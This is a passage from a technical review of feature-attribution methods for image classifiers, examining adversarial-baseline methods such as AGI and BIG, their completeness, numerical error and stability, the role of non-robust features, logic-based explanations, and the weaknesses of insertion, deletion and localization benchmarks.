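Pan and colleagues claim that AGI is complete, and Wang and colleagues accept this, but a table in *ABE* marks it as not complete. For a single rival, AGI meets the definition of completeness, apart from step-size errors. Lerma and Lucas proved that attributions along any smooth path add up to the correct total if the output's rate of change is bounded and its gradient exists at almost every point on the path. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the first condition, and they meet the second unless the path runs along a kink.

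The path can also depend on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) starts from a fixed baseline and, at each step, moves only the tenth of the pixels with the smallest slopes toward their final values. This is meant to keep the path away from steep areas that add noise. The method still satisfies completeness.

The difficulty with AGI comes from adding up several rivals. If the method samples $K$ rivals and the search for rival $k$ ends at $x'_k$, the attributions add up to

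$$\sum_k \big(p_c(x) - p_c(x'_k)\big) = K\,p_c(x) - \sum_k p_c(x'_k)$$

Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 for the original image and 0.2 at each of 20 endpoints. The attributions then add up to 14, which no single baseline could produce because a probability can't change by more than 1. Dividing them by 20 gives a total of 0.7, which is the class's probability at the input minus its average probability at the endpoints. So AGI is complete for each rival separately, and an averaged version is complete relative to the average endpoint probability, but the published sum does not meet a definition of completeness that refers to one baseline.

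*ABE* says that AGI satisfies completeness only "locally, rather than globally", without defining either word. If "locally" means along each search, the paper's table is correct about the sum. But the table also credits IG with sensitivity, which the paper defines as requiring a non-zero attribution for every feature that differs from the baseline whenever the output differs. IG fails this test if the model ignores one of those features.

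When the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, IG with a fixed baseline gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature. BIG loses this property. In the model with the margin $2a + b - 2$, raising $b$ from 3 to 300 without changing $a$ raises BIG's attribution for $a$ from 2.4 to 240, because the boundary is now farther away and the shortest route to it changes both features more.

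Zhu and colleagues present this loss of linearity as an advantage. They argue that attack-based methods escape the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concern methods that are both complete and linear, and will therefore perform better than random selection. This does not follow, because a theorem implies nothing about how well a method performs if the method does not meet its conditions.

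### Numerical error

Completeness holds for the exact integral, but software usually approximates it with a sum over a limited number of points. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured the resulting error. Their algorithm, ExactLine, follows a line through a ReLU network layer by layer and finds every point where a unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant between consecutive points, so one gradient per segment is enough to compute IG exactly.

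They tested three CIFAR-10 networks with a black baseline. For the approximate version, they chose the number of points in the usual way, by checking that the attributions added up to roughly the right total. The attributions still differed from the exact values by 25%, 24% and 45% on average. This check is not enough because errors in different pixels can cancel out in the total.

The exact calculation needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image, depending on the network. The ordinary sum needed 137 to 269 points on average to come reliably within 5% of the exact values, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92 to 223. These averages exclude images that required more than 1,000 points.

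BIG uses the trapezoidal rule with only 20 points, but its line is much shorter than one from a black image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values, and if they average one half, its distance from a black image is at least about 28. The boundary points that Wang and colleagues found for a standard CIFAR-10 network were 0.12 away on average, less than a two-hundredth as far. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a line toward an adversarial example crosses about 1.8 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction, which offsets only a little of the shorter line's advantage. Unless the regions are far more crowded near photographs than elsewhere, 20 points may well be enough, though this is an estimate based on different networks, not a measurement of BIG's error.

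AGI is at much greater risk. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.05 in each of the 150,528 color values of an ImageNet photograph covers a distance of about 19, roughly 35 times the average distance to BIG's boundary points on ImageNet. AGI uses a single gradient for the whole step. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to an adversarial example and found an average difference of more than 250%. The gradient at the start of a long step can therefore be a poor approximation for the rest of the step.

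### Stability under small changes to the input

The most detailed recent measurements of stability come from Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They added random noise of up to 0.1 per color value to 100 ImageNet photographs, 50 times each, and recorded the largest resulting change in the attributions. They also calculated a relative version, which divides the proportional change in the attributions by the proportional change in the photograph. Their own method, ERIG, divides each change in output among the pixels according to their squared slopes, and a setting called the temperature makes the division more even. These are the results for the network ResNet101, where lower values mean more stable attributions:

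| Method | Largest change | Largest relative change |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.07 |

The two measures rank the older methods in opposite orders. ERIG is the most stable on both, but its advantage over IG is about 8,000-fold on the absolute measure and 28-fold on the relative one. Much of the larger figure probably comes from ERIG spreading the output over all the pixels, which makes its attributions small and leaves them little room to change in absolute terms.

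None of the methods tested uses an adversarial baseline. "BIG" in these results refers to Blur IG, an unrelated method that gradually blurs the image. The closest comparison is Guided IG, because its path depends on the model. On all six networks, its attributions changed less than IG's in absolute terms, but on four they changed more in relative terms. A path that adapts to the model is therefore not consistently more or less stable than a straight line.

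The same test would be severe for boundary-based methods. The noise moved each photograph on ResNet101 by about 22, which is 40 times the average distance to BIG's boundary points on ImageNet if the pixel scales match. The search would have to find a new boundary point each time. Noise much smaller than the distance to the boundary would give a better idea of how often the nearest boundary changes.

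A method can also easily be stable without being useful, by giving every pixel the same attribution whatever the image. Myana and colleagues found that raising the temperature too far had nearly this effect, leaving attributions that were stable but no longer distinguished informative pixels from the rest. They warn that stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

### The case for explicit choices

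Despite these dependencies, supporters can still prefer adversarial baselines to a black image because adversarial baselines depend partly on the model and the input. This defense is partly right for BIG, which aims to find the nearest boundary point. If two attacks find different points, the closer one is better. The attack, step size and stopping rule therefore affect only the quality of the approximation, which more computation can improve. No comparable measurement can show that a black baseline is better than a white one.

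The defense is weaker for AGI because its algorithm does not look for the closest adversarial example. Its step size and stopping rule partly define the explanation, and a user has no target to check them against.

More computation cannot settle which rival, which output or which distance measure to use. The rival and the output correspond to questions a user can understand, such as why the model preferred "koala" to "polecat" and by how much. The distance measure is harder to justify, because few users would have a reason to prefer Euclidean distance between photographs to the largest change in any pixel. Yet in the linear example, the first feature's share of the margin ranged from 67% to 100% depending only on the distance measure. A user can at least repeat the search with a second distance measure and rely only on the features that rank highly in both searches.

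## Does crossing the boundary reveal the features the model uses?

Even if two searches with different distance measures agree on the important features, those features may have little to do with why the network predicted "koala". The change that moves a photograph across the boundary is usually too faint for a person to see. An explanation based on that change might describe a weakness of the network and miss the features that normally lead it to predict "koala".

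Crossing the boundary can pick out the feature to which the model is most sensitive, even when another feature contributes just as much to the margin. Suppose feature $a$ averages 1 in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature $b$ averages 0.1 and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are normally distributed and independent within each class. They are equally informative, since each average lies one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so its margin is proportional to $a + 10b$. At the typical input $(1, 0.1)$, each feature contributes 1 to a margin of 2, and IG with a baseline of zero divides the credit equally. But the nearest boundary point is about $(0.98, -0.10)$. Reaching it requires moving $b$ ten times as far as $a$, and BIG gives $b$ 99% of the margin.

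### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns an attack changes are often real features of the data, which classifiers learn because they help. Let $f(x)$ be the value of a feature and let the label $y$ be 1 or $-1$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

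$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose the attacker in the example can move each feature by 0.2. The average for $a$ falls from 1 to 0.8, so $a$ is robust. The average for $b$ falls from 0.1 to $-0.1$, so $b$ now points to the wrong class. It is a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, whether it comes from robust or non-robust features.

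To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled. For each training image, they chose another class, used a targeted attack to make a standard network assign the image to that class, and relabeled the image to match. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation toward "cat" was labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

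| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random new classes, the visible content of an image is nearly unrelated to its label, though later analysis found that a small part of the accuracy could still come from visible features. The fixed assignment is a stricter test. If every dog image is labelled "cat", a network that learned the visible features would call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. The 43.7% accuracy with the fixed assignment must therefore come mostly from the perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments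 and obtained 62.0% with random classes and 33.4% with the fixed assignment.

This experiment is good evidence that an attack can act on features that networks use to classify ordinary photographs. It is weaker evidence that a heatmap shows those features in a particular photograph. The new network learned "cat" from what the attack had added to the dog pictures, so the experiment concerns evidence for the new class. It did not measure how much the original prediction of "dog" depended on the patterns that the attack removed. This matters less when the heatmap is used to explain the margin between the "dog" and "cat" scores, because the absence of cat features contributes to that margin. But someone who reads the heatmap as showing what makes the picture a dog would misunderstand it.

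### Weaknesses of a single network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not work this way, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses of one trained network that correspond to no predictive pattern in the data. To find these bugs, they trained four more networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. If an attack on one network changes a real feature, the other four networks' predictions should also change. They measured the change in the four networks' average prediction and divided it by the typical difference in that prediction between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks' predictions also change class, and a value near 0 suggests a bug.

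The result depended heavily on the size of the attack. For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 when no color value could change by more than 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The problem is therefore greatest for methods that look for the nearest boundary point. Crawford and colleagues estimate that altering such a network's prediction by changing real features requires moving an image an average distance of 0.38. The boundary points that Wang and colleagues found for their own CIFAR-10 ResNet50 were only 0.12 away on average. The two networks differ, but the comparison suggests that many of BIG's baselines on CIFAR-10 are bugs.

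A low score alone does not prove that an attack found a blind spot, because a very small step along a real feature would also barely affect the other four networks. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably form a continuum. Their clearest evidence comes from attacks designed not to affect other networks. When they repeated the relabeling experiment with these attacks, accuracy fell to 11.3% for random new classes and 7.8% for fixed ones, so the network learned almost nothing from the perturbations. These examples were also fragile. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or color change, only 3.9% kept the attacker's target class and 85.7% returned to the original class, whereas ordinary attacks of the same strength kept the target class 95.1% of the time. A user could test an adversarial baseline with the same transformations, but only if it lies some way past the boundary,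 because almost any change can alter the class of a point exactly on the boundary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the account of Ilyas and colleagues more broadly. Part of the dispute concerns a training set that Ilyas and colleagues built to contain mainly the features of a robust model. Ordinary training on this set gives some robustness, but much less than training on attacks does. In Crawford and colleagues' version, 2.0% of images withstood an attack of 8/255 after ordinary training on the set, compared with 61.6% after training on attacks. According to Crawford and colleagues, the 2023 paper took this gap as a sign that robust features are not enough for a robust model. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, because a dataset cannot dictate which features a network extracts from it. If so,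 even a complete list of the predictive patterns in the data would not reveal which of them a given network uses.

The invisible patterns may also be more closely tied to visible features than they appear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are only artifacts of the dataset from those that respond to tiny patterns but are entangled with visible, meaningful features. A perturbation can therefore look like noise even when the feature it disturbs normally accompanies something visible, such as the shape of an ear.

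### A faithful explanation need not make sense to a person

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a different question from whether a person can understand it. If a network relies on non-robust features, a faithful heatmap may look like scattered noise, and a neat outline of the animal in the image may misrepresent what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models use such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. They add that methods which build human expectations into the explanation hide features that the model finds predictive. The smoothness terms in FRInGe may hide features this way, since they would suppress a finely textured feature along with adversarial noise.

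An explanation can also be faithful to one aspect of a model and reveal little about another. Even if the nearest boundary point is a bug, it is useful to an engineer who wants to know how fragile the prediction is, but not to a doctor who wants to know what in the scan led to the diagnosis.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also asks whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could perceive them. The answer affects whether a model that relies on them has made a mistake, but not whether an attribution should report them.

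### Do the gradients of robust models follow the boundary?

Attributions for robust models are usually cleaner and more concentrated on the object. Ilyas and colleagues would explain this by the features such models learn. Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, which is that a robust model's gradient at the input is closer to the normal of the nearest boundary. Their Proposition 1 assumes that around the input $x$ the gradient $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. If the nearest boundary point $x'$ lies within the area where this holds, and $n$ is the boundary's normal there, then

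$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The one-step proof takes $n$ to be the gradient at $x'$ and applies the assumption to that point. (As with BSM, this gradient is the normal only if it is the gradient of the margin.) The bound can be too loose to be informative. For the earlier margin $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ at $(0, 2)$, the gradient jumps by about 2.24 at a distance of 0.45, so $\lambda$ must be at least 5. The boundary is 2 away, which gives a bound of 10. The gradients at the point and at the boundary actually differ by 2.24, and their lengths are only 2.83 and 1, so the bound does not restrict their directions at all.

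For networks smoothed by averaging over random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Theorem 1 limits the gap between the gradients at the input and at the closest adversarial example to roughly a constant divided by $\sigma$. But the theorem covers only a network of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, whose smoothed gradient always points along $w$, so it limits only the difference in the gradients' lengths. The proof also uses a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary where it needs a maximum. Wang and colleagues measured the gap for ResNet50 on 500 images and found that it shrank as the noise increased. However, averaging over more noise can shorten the gradients, which would reduce the gap even if their directions did not change.

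Their main measurements compare ordinary attributions with boundary-based ones on ImageNet. Each robust model trained on attacks with a limit on either the straight-line distance or the largest change to any color value:

| Average gap | Standard | Robust, distance up to 3 | Robust, changes up to 4/255 | Robust, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and BSM | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
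| IG and AGI | 13.52 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| IG and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the saliency map and BSM fell from about 60 to 1.23. The gap is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and Wang and colleagues do not describe scaling them to the same length first, so shorter gradients alone would shrink it. For example, the perpendicular gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ are 14.1 apart. Dividing both by 20 leaves them perpendicular but reduces the gap to 0.71.

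Robust models should have shorter gradients, since for a given margin, a more distant boundary means a shorter gradient. The average distance to the boundary on ImageNet was 2.62 for the robust model in the table's second column of figures, against 0.55 for the standard model. If their margins were similar, the robust model's gradients would be about a fifth as long, which would explain part, but not all, of the twentyfold reduction from 8.48 to 0.41. The cosine distances in Wang and colleagues' slides, which ignore length, also show much smaller angles for robust models. Robust models are therefore better aligned, but by less than the ratio of 8.48 to 0.41 suggests.

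Wang and colleagues conclude that on a robust model, the standard methods, which need less computation, give effectively the same explanations as the boundary-based ones. Their localization results support this for the saliency map and BSM, which both placed 0.60 of their positive attribution inside the box on the robust ResNet50. IG and BIG still differed, at 0.65 and 0.74.

### Robust training changes what there is to explain

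A robust model is a different model from the standard one, so a clear explanation of it does not explain the standard model. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed two normally distributed classes, as in the example with $a$ and $b$, and proved that robust training makes the classifier behave as though the features' variances were larger and more alike. Adding 0.5 to both variances illustrates the effect without the complicated exact formula. The weights change from $(1, 10)$ to about $(0.67, 0.20)$. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages falls from 79 degrees to 11, which makes the gradient look far more sensible. BIG's share for $b$ falls from 99% to 8%. Both explanations correctly describe the boundary of their own model, and they differ because the robust model uses $b$ less.

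Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, describe how this happens during training. In a one-layer network, an attack that can move every feature by $\varepsilon$ in effect subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each feature's strength. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $a$ still has a strength of 0.8, but $b$ has a strength of $-0.1$, so training pushes $b$'s weight toward zero. They proved that the weights of weak features shrink on average, and that small weights lead to small IG attributions. The proof does not apply to deep networks, but in experiments with deep networks trained on digits and clothing, IG attributions were also concentrated on fewer pixels.

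Robust models also use features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) followed a network through 200 passes over CIFAR-10. For each class, they recorded how much each feature in the last hidden layer added to the class score, then compared the classes. The network was most robust after 108 passes, when it relied heavily on shared features. Later it relied more on features exclusive to one class, and its robustness to attacks on new images declined.

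An explanation based on a single boundary can miss features the model uses. If wheels raise the scores for "automobile" and "truck" by the same amount, they don't change the margin between the two. The nearest boundary to a car image is quite likely to be the one with "truck", and an explanation of that margin would assign the wheels no importance, even though they separate the car from a bird or a frog. Explaining the margin over each of several other classes separately would show the wheels' effect.

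Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change how a model is trained to improve its explanations. They call a changed input faithful if it fits what the model has learned about the target class, and plausible if it fits real data from that class. During training, they search for changed inputs that the model would assign to a different class, and penalize the model when these inputs differ from real examples of that class. They also use inputs from partway through the search as adversarial examples. The training reduced implausibility by up to 90% and made the models more robust. Developers can use this method to get boundary crossings that make sense to people, but it doesn't help explain a model that is already in use.

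### A planted block with no information

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network should need to classify an ordinary photograph. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they did know, for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image and so carries no information about the class. The digit is placed at random in the top or bottom block.

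Gradients of standard networks highlighted both the digit and the uninformative block, while gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit. This held for both a ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network. Shah and colleagues attribute the error to what they call feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that this happens in a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

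In such a case, the gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity, since a few strokes of another digit in the empty block might change the output. But it is a poor guide to what produced this particular prediction. Crossing the boundary can mislead in the same way. Suppose a linear model adds the signals in the top and bottom blocks, so that its margin is $t + b$, where each signal is 1 or $-1$ if the block contains a digit and 0 if it is empty. A digit with signal 1 in the top block gives the input $(1, 0)$ and a margin of 1. The nearest boundary point is $(0.5, -0.5)$, where the digit is half erased and an opposite one is half drawn in the empty block. BIG therefore gives each block 0.5, while IG with a baseline of zero correctly gives $(1, 0)$.

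Shah and colleagues did not test boundary-based methods, so we don't know how BIG or AGI would do on BlockMNIST. But the linear model shows that feature leakage can occur even when a method reaches the true nearest boundary. A fixed baseline is better in this case, because zero means that no digit is present.

### What a crossing proves

Logic allows a more exact account of what we can infer from a crossing. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Minimal means that removing any value would lose the guarantee. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. They proved that every explanation differs from every counterexample in the value of at least one feature they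 share. Otherwise some input would match both, and the model would have to give it two predictions.

Take a classifier that says yes when "$a$ and ($b$ or $c$)" is true. The explanations for a yes are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$, and the counterexamples are $\{\text{not } a\}$ and $\{\text{not } b, \text{not } c\}$. Each pair conflicts:

| Explanation | Conflict with {not a} | Conflict with {not b, not c} |
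|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | b |
| {a, c} | a | c |

This makes it possible to compute the explanations from the counterexamples. A set that contradicts $\{\text{not } a\}$ must contain $a$, and one that contradicts $\{\text{not } b, \text{not } c\}$ must contain $b$ or $c$. The smallest sets that meet both conditions are the two explanations. The same procedure turns explanations into counterexamples.

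The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) separates this result about a whole model from a similar one about a single input. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all true, the smallest groups of features that can reverse the yes when changed are $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$, and every explanation must include at least one feature from each group. In a simpler case from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), changing either feature 2 or feature 3 alone reverses the prediction, so the only explanation is $\{2, 3\}$.

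A successful attack on one input therefore proves that any set of features sufficient for the prediction includes at least one that the attack changed. If the attack turned off only $a$, then $a$ is in every explanation. But the attack doesn't show whether $b$ or $c$ is in any of them, and determining the explanations requires the complete list of counterexamples. The result is almost uninformative for photographs, because an attack with signed steps changes almost all of the 150,528 color values and so proves only that a sufficient set contains at least one of the changed values. The theorem also doesn't measure how much each feature contributes. The scores in a heatmap come from the gradients and the path, and the change in prediction is not evidence that those scores are correct.

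Crossing the boundary by changing only a few features proves more about which features the model uses. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a group of $k$ features whose change can reverse the prediction corresponds to an adversarial example that alters $k$ features. For drawing logical conclusions, it is therefore better to count the altered features than to measure straight-line distance.

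*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) extends the duality to changes within a fixed distance. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, leaves no adversarial example within that distance. Take the margin $2a + b - 2$ at $(1, 3)$, where each feature may move by up to 2. Fixing $a$ keeps the margin at 1 or more, but fixing $b$ lets it fall to $-1$, so the only explanation is $\{a\}$. If the limit is 1.2, fixing either feature is enough, so $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are both explanations. Unlike an attribution, an explanation of this kind includes the size of the change it covers.

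### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether an adversarial example is an explanation at all. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to change a decision, for example that a bank would have accepted an application if the applicant had a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer loan. The same optimization produces both, by searching for a nearby input with a different prediction. An influential early paper on counterfactual explanations called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ.

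Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is whether the changed features mean anything to people, as salary does to an applicant and the brightness of a single pixel does not. They conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require interpreting the hidden layers.

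Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are not equivalent. He points out that a classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may have its correct label. The handwritten 4 that a generator turned into a 9 is a correctly labelled counterfactual, while an imperceptibly altered koala that the network calls a polecat is an adversarial example.

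Freiesleben's other condition is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an attacker can use any misclassified input that is close enough. The counterfactual must be closer because any unnecessary change looks like a cause. Suppose a higher income would have reversed a bank's decision, but the search also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. BIG is designed to meet this condition, but AGI is not, and it changes nearly every pixel. Multiplying each pixel's change by its gradient gives a score of zero to pixels the model ignores. This removes the most obvious false causes, but leaves pixels that affect the output and did not need to change.

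For photographs, the closest input that gets a different prediction is usually misclassified. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images of different classes lie far apart and cover very little of the space of possible images, so a nearby image with another label probably lies where the network has had no training. He leaves open whether a distance measure closer to human judgments of similarity would lead to fewer misclassified images and more real alternatives.

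## Do the test scores show that an explanation is right?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have not settled on theoretical grounds which methods to trust, so most papers rely on test scores. AGI and IG are useful for checking those scores because three papers from 2025 and 2026 compare the two methods on ImageNet photographs.

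### Three comparisons of the same two methods

Yavari and colleagues tested FAMPE and five older methods on 1,000 photographs for each of five networks. These are some of the results (higher insertion and lower deletion are better):

| Method | Insertion, average | Deletion, average | Insertion, MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.222 | 0.185 | 0.334 |
| AGI | 0.334 | 0.156 | 0.293 |
| AttEXplore | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.383 |
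| FAMPE, one balance per network | 0.425 | 0.129 | 0.442 |
| FAMPE, balance chosen per image | 0.460 | 0.123 | 0.476 |

On average, AGI falls between IG and AttEXplore on both scores, but its rank varies by network. On MaxViT-T, its insertion score is below IG's and its deletion score is the worst of any method. On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, it has the best deletion score, ahead of FAMPE.

In *ABE*, Zhu and colleagues used the same five networks. There AGI has a higher insertion score than IG on every network, including MaxViT-T (0.645 against 0.542), but a worse deletion score on every network. *FRInGe* compares its own method with ten others on about 1,000 photographs and six networks. AGI has a lower insertion score than IG on all six, though on VGG-19 the gap is only 0.002, and it has the worst deletion score of all eleven methods on every network. Averaging over the networks in each paper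 gives three different verdicts:

| Comparison | Insertion, AGI | Insertion, IG | Deletion, AGI | Deletion, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABE, five networks | 0.523 | 0.296 | 0.087 | 0.070 |
| FAMPE, five networks | 0.334 | 0.222 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| FRInGe, six networks | 0.473 | 0.525 | 0.276 | 0.241 |

Yavari and colleagues give a reason to expect such conflicts. The scores depend on the sample of photographs, the number of pixels restored at each step, the image that replaces the missing pixels and the preprocessing, and none of these is standard across papers. For example, *FRInGe* ranks pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks near the top, and restoring it early can lower the model's confidence. *FRInGe* also rescales the confidence curve so that the blurred photograph scores 0 and the original scores 1. Nobody has tested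 which of these differences reverses the order of AGI and IG.

The choice of replacement image can also favor a particular method. The insertion test in *FRInGe* starts from a blurred photograph and restores sharp pixels, beginning with those given the highest attribution. Blur IG adds up gradients along a path from a blurred photograph to the sharp one. A pixel in a patch of clear sky barely changes along this path, so it gets little attribution and the test restores it late. This hardly affects the score because the blurred pixel was almost the same. Blur IG therefore ranks pixels roughly by how much the test will change them. Of the eleven methods, Blur IG had the best average insertion and deletion scores on all six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek consider this match a plausible reason, but only a test with a different replacement image could settle it.

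### What happens when pixels disappear

A photograph with a third of its pixels blurred or blackened is unlike anything in the training set. As Pan and colleagues objected, the model's confidence may then fall even if those pixels did not matter, and the explanation still gets a better deletion score.

A margin with three pixels shows how far this can go:

$$m = 3a - 5(b - c)^2$$

Pixel $a$ belongs to the object, while $b$ and $c$ are neighboring background pixels that normally match. All three have the value 1, so the margin is 3, and IG with a black baseline attributes all of it to $a$. Blackening $a$ lowers the margin to 0, while blackening $b$ creates an edge that was not in the photograph and lowers the margin to $-2$. A heatmap that ranks $b$ first, then $a$, then $c$ therefore gets a better deletion score than one that ranks $a$ first. Yet blackening both $b$ and $c$ leaves the margin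 at 3, so together they contribute nothing.

Many authors respond by treating insertion as the main score, as Yavari and colleagues do. This makes some sense, because almost any damage can lower a model's confidence in "goldfinch", but few accidental patterns will raise it from near zero. However, the early images in an insertion test, with a few sharp dots on a blur, are at least as strange as those in a deletion test. The test also seems to give higher scores to heatmaps made of large connected patches. Restoring a whole beak at once gives the network something it can recognize, while restoring the same number of scattered pixels may not, even if those pixels mattered more in the intact photograph. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, has a higher insertion score than AGI on four of the five networks in *ABE*, but its average deletion score is 0.218, about three times IG's, and lower is better.

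### Where the object is and what the model used

Localization scores don't require altered images, but they measure only where an attribution falls. If a network recognizes a boat partly from the water around it, a faithful heatmap will highlight some of the water and score lower as a result.

A heatmap can also score high by chance, because the boxes cover about half of the average photograph. Yavari and colleagues found that 49% of the attribution in a heatmap of random values fell inside the boxes. AttEXplore's 68% and FAMPE's 69% are clearly above chance, but they look better than they are when compared with 0 instead of 49%.

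*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses outlines that follow the object's shape instead of boxes. It mainly covers methods that pass relevance back through a network layer by layer, and it tests each method with two groups of settings, one chosen for localization and one for faithfulness. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the paper's new method put 71% of its attribution on the object, against 64% for the best older method. But an older method did better when the experimenters replaced the 20% of pixels that each heatmap ranked highest. The area under the model's output curve, where lower is better, was 7.48 for the new method and 6.43 for the best older one. Even with settings chosen for faithfulness, the new method reached only 6.78. This second test has the weaknesses of all removal tests, so it does not prove that the better localizer was less faithful, but it does show that neither test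 can replace the other.

A localization score can also depend on details unrelated to the object or the model. In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel is on the object. KernelSHAP scored a hit for 96% of the photographs, the best result in the same comparison. But KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a region the same value, and the program counted a hit if any pixel in the top region was on the object. When the experimenters instead picked one pixel at random from that region, KernelSHAP no longer had the best result.

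### Tuning a method on its own test

Yavari and colleagues tried 11 values of $\alpha$, which sets FAMPE's balance between coarse and fine detail, on each network and reported the highest average insertion score on the same 1,000 photographs. Some of the gain over AttEXplore could therefore come from having 11 attempts. They found that the values next to the best one also beat AttEXplore on the four networks where FAMPE improved, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. FAMPE can also pick $\alpha$ for each image by a rough insertion score. This is more directly circular, and Yavari and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gain is not independent evidence of a better explanation.

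They therefore checked localization as well, using the pointing game and the share of attribution inside the boxes. That gives ten comparisons on five networks:

| Comparison | Networks with better insertion | Better localization | Worse localization | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMPE with one balance per network, against AttEXplore | 4 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| FAMPE with a balance per image, against one balance per network | 5 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

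Most of the improvement in localization came from MaxViT-T. On VGG-16, FAMPE's insertion score rose while the share of its attribution inside the boxes fell. On Inception-v3, choosing $\alpha$ for each image raised FAMPE's insertion score, but it still scored below AttEXplore on both localization measures. Yavari and colleagues conclude that anyone who tunes a method on insertion should validate it with an independent measure, but they do not treat the localization result as proof that insertion is wrong.

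The same caution applies to other methods. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on a combination of insertion, deletion and a third score, using some of the photographs on which they later reported results. *ABE* goes further and can select explanations automatically by their insertion and deletion scores. A user who relies on this feature will see the heatmap that scores best, and can no longer use those scores to judge it.

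### Scoring the size of attributions

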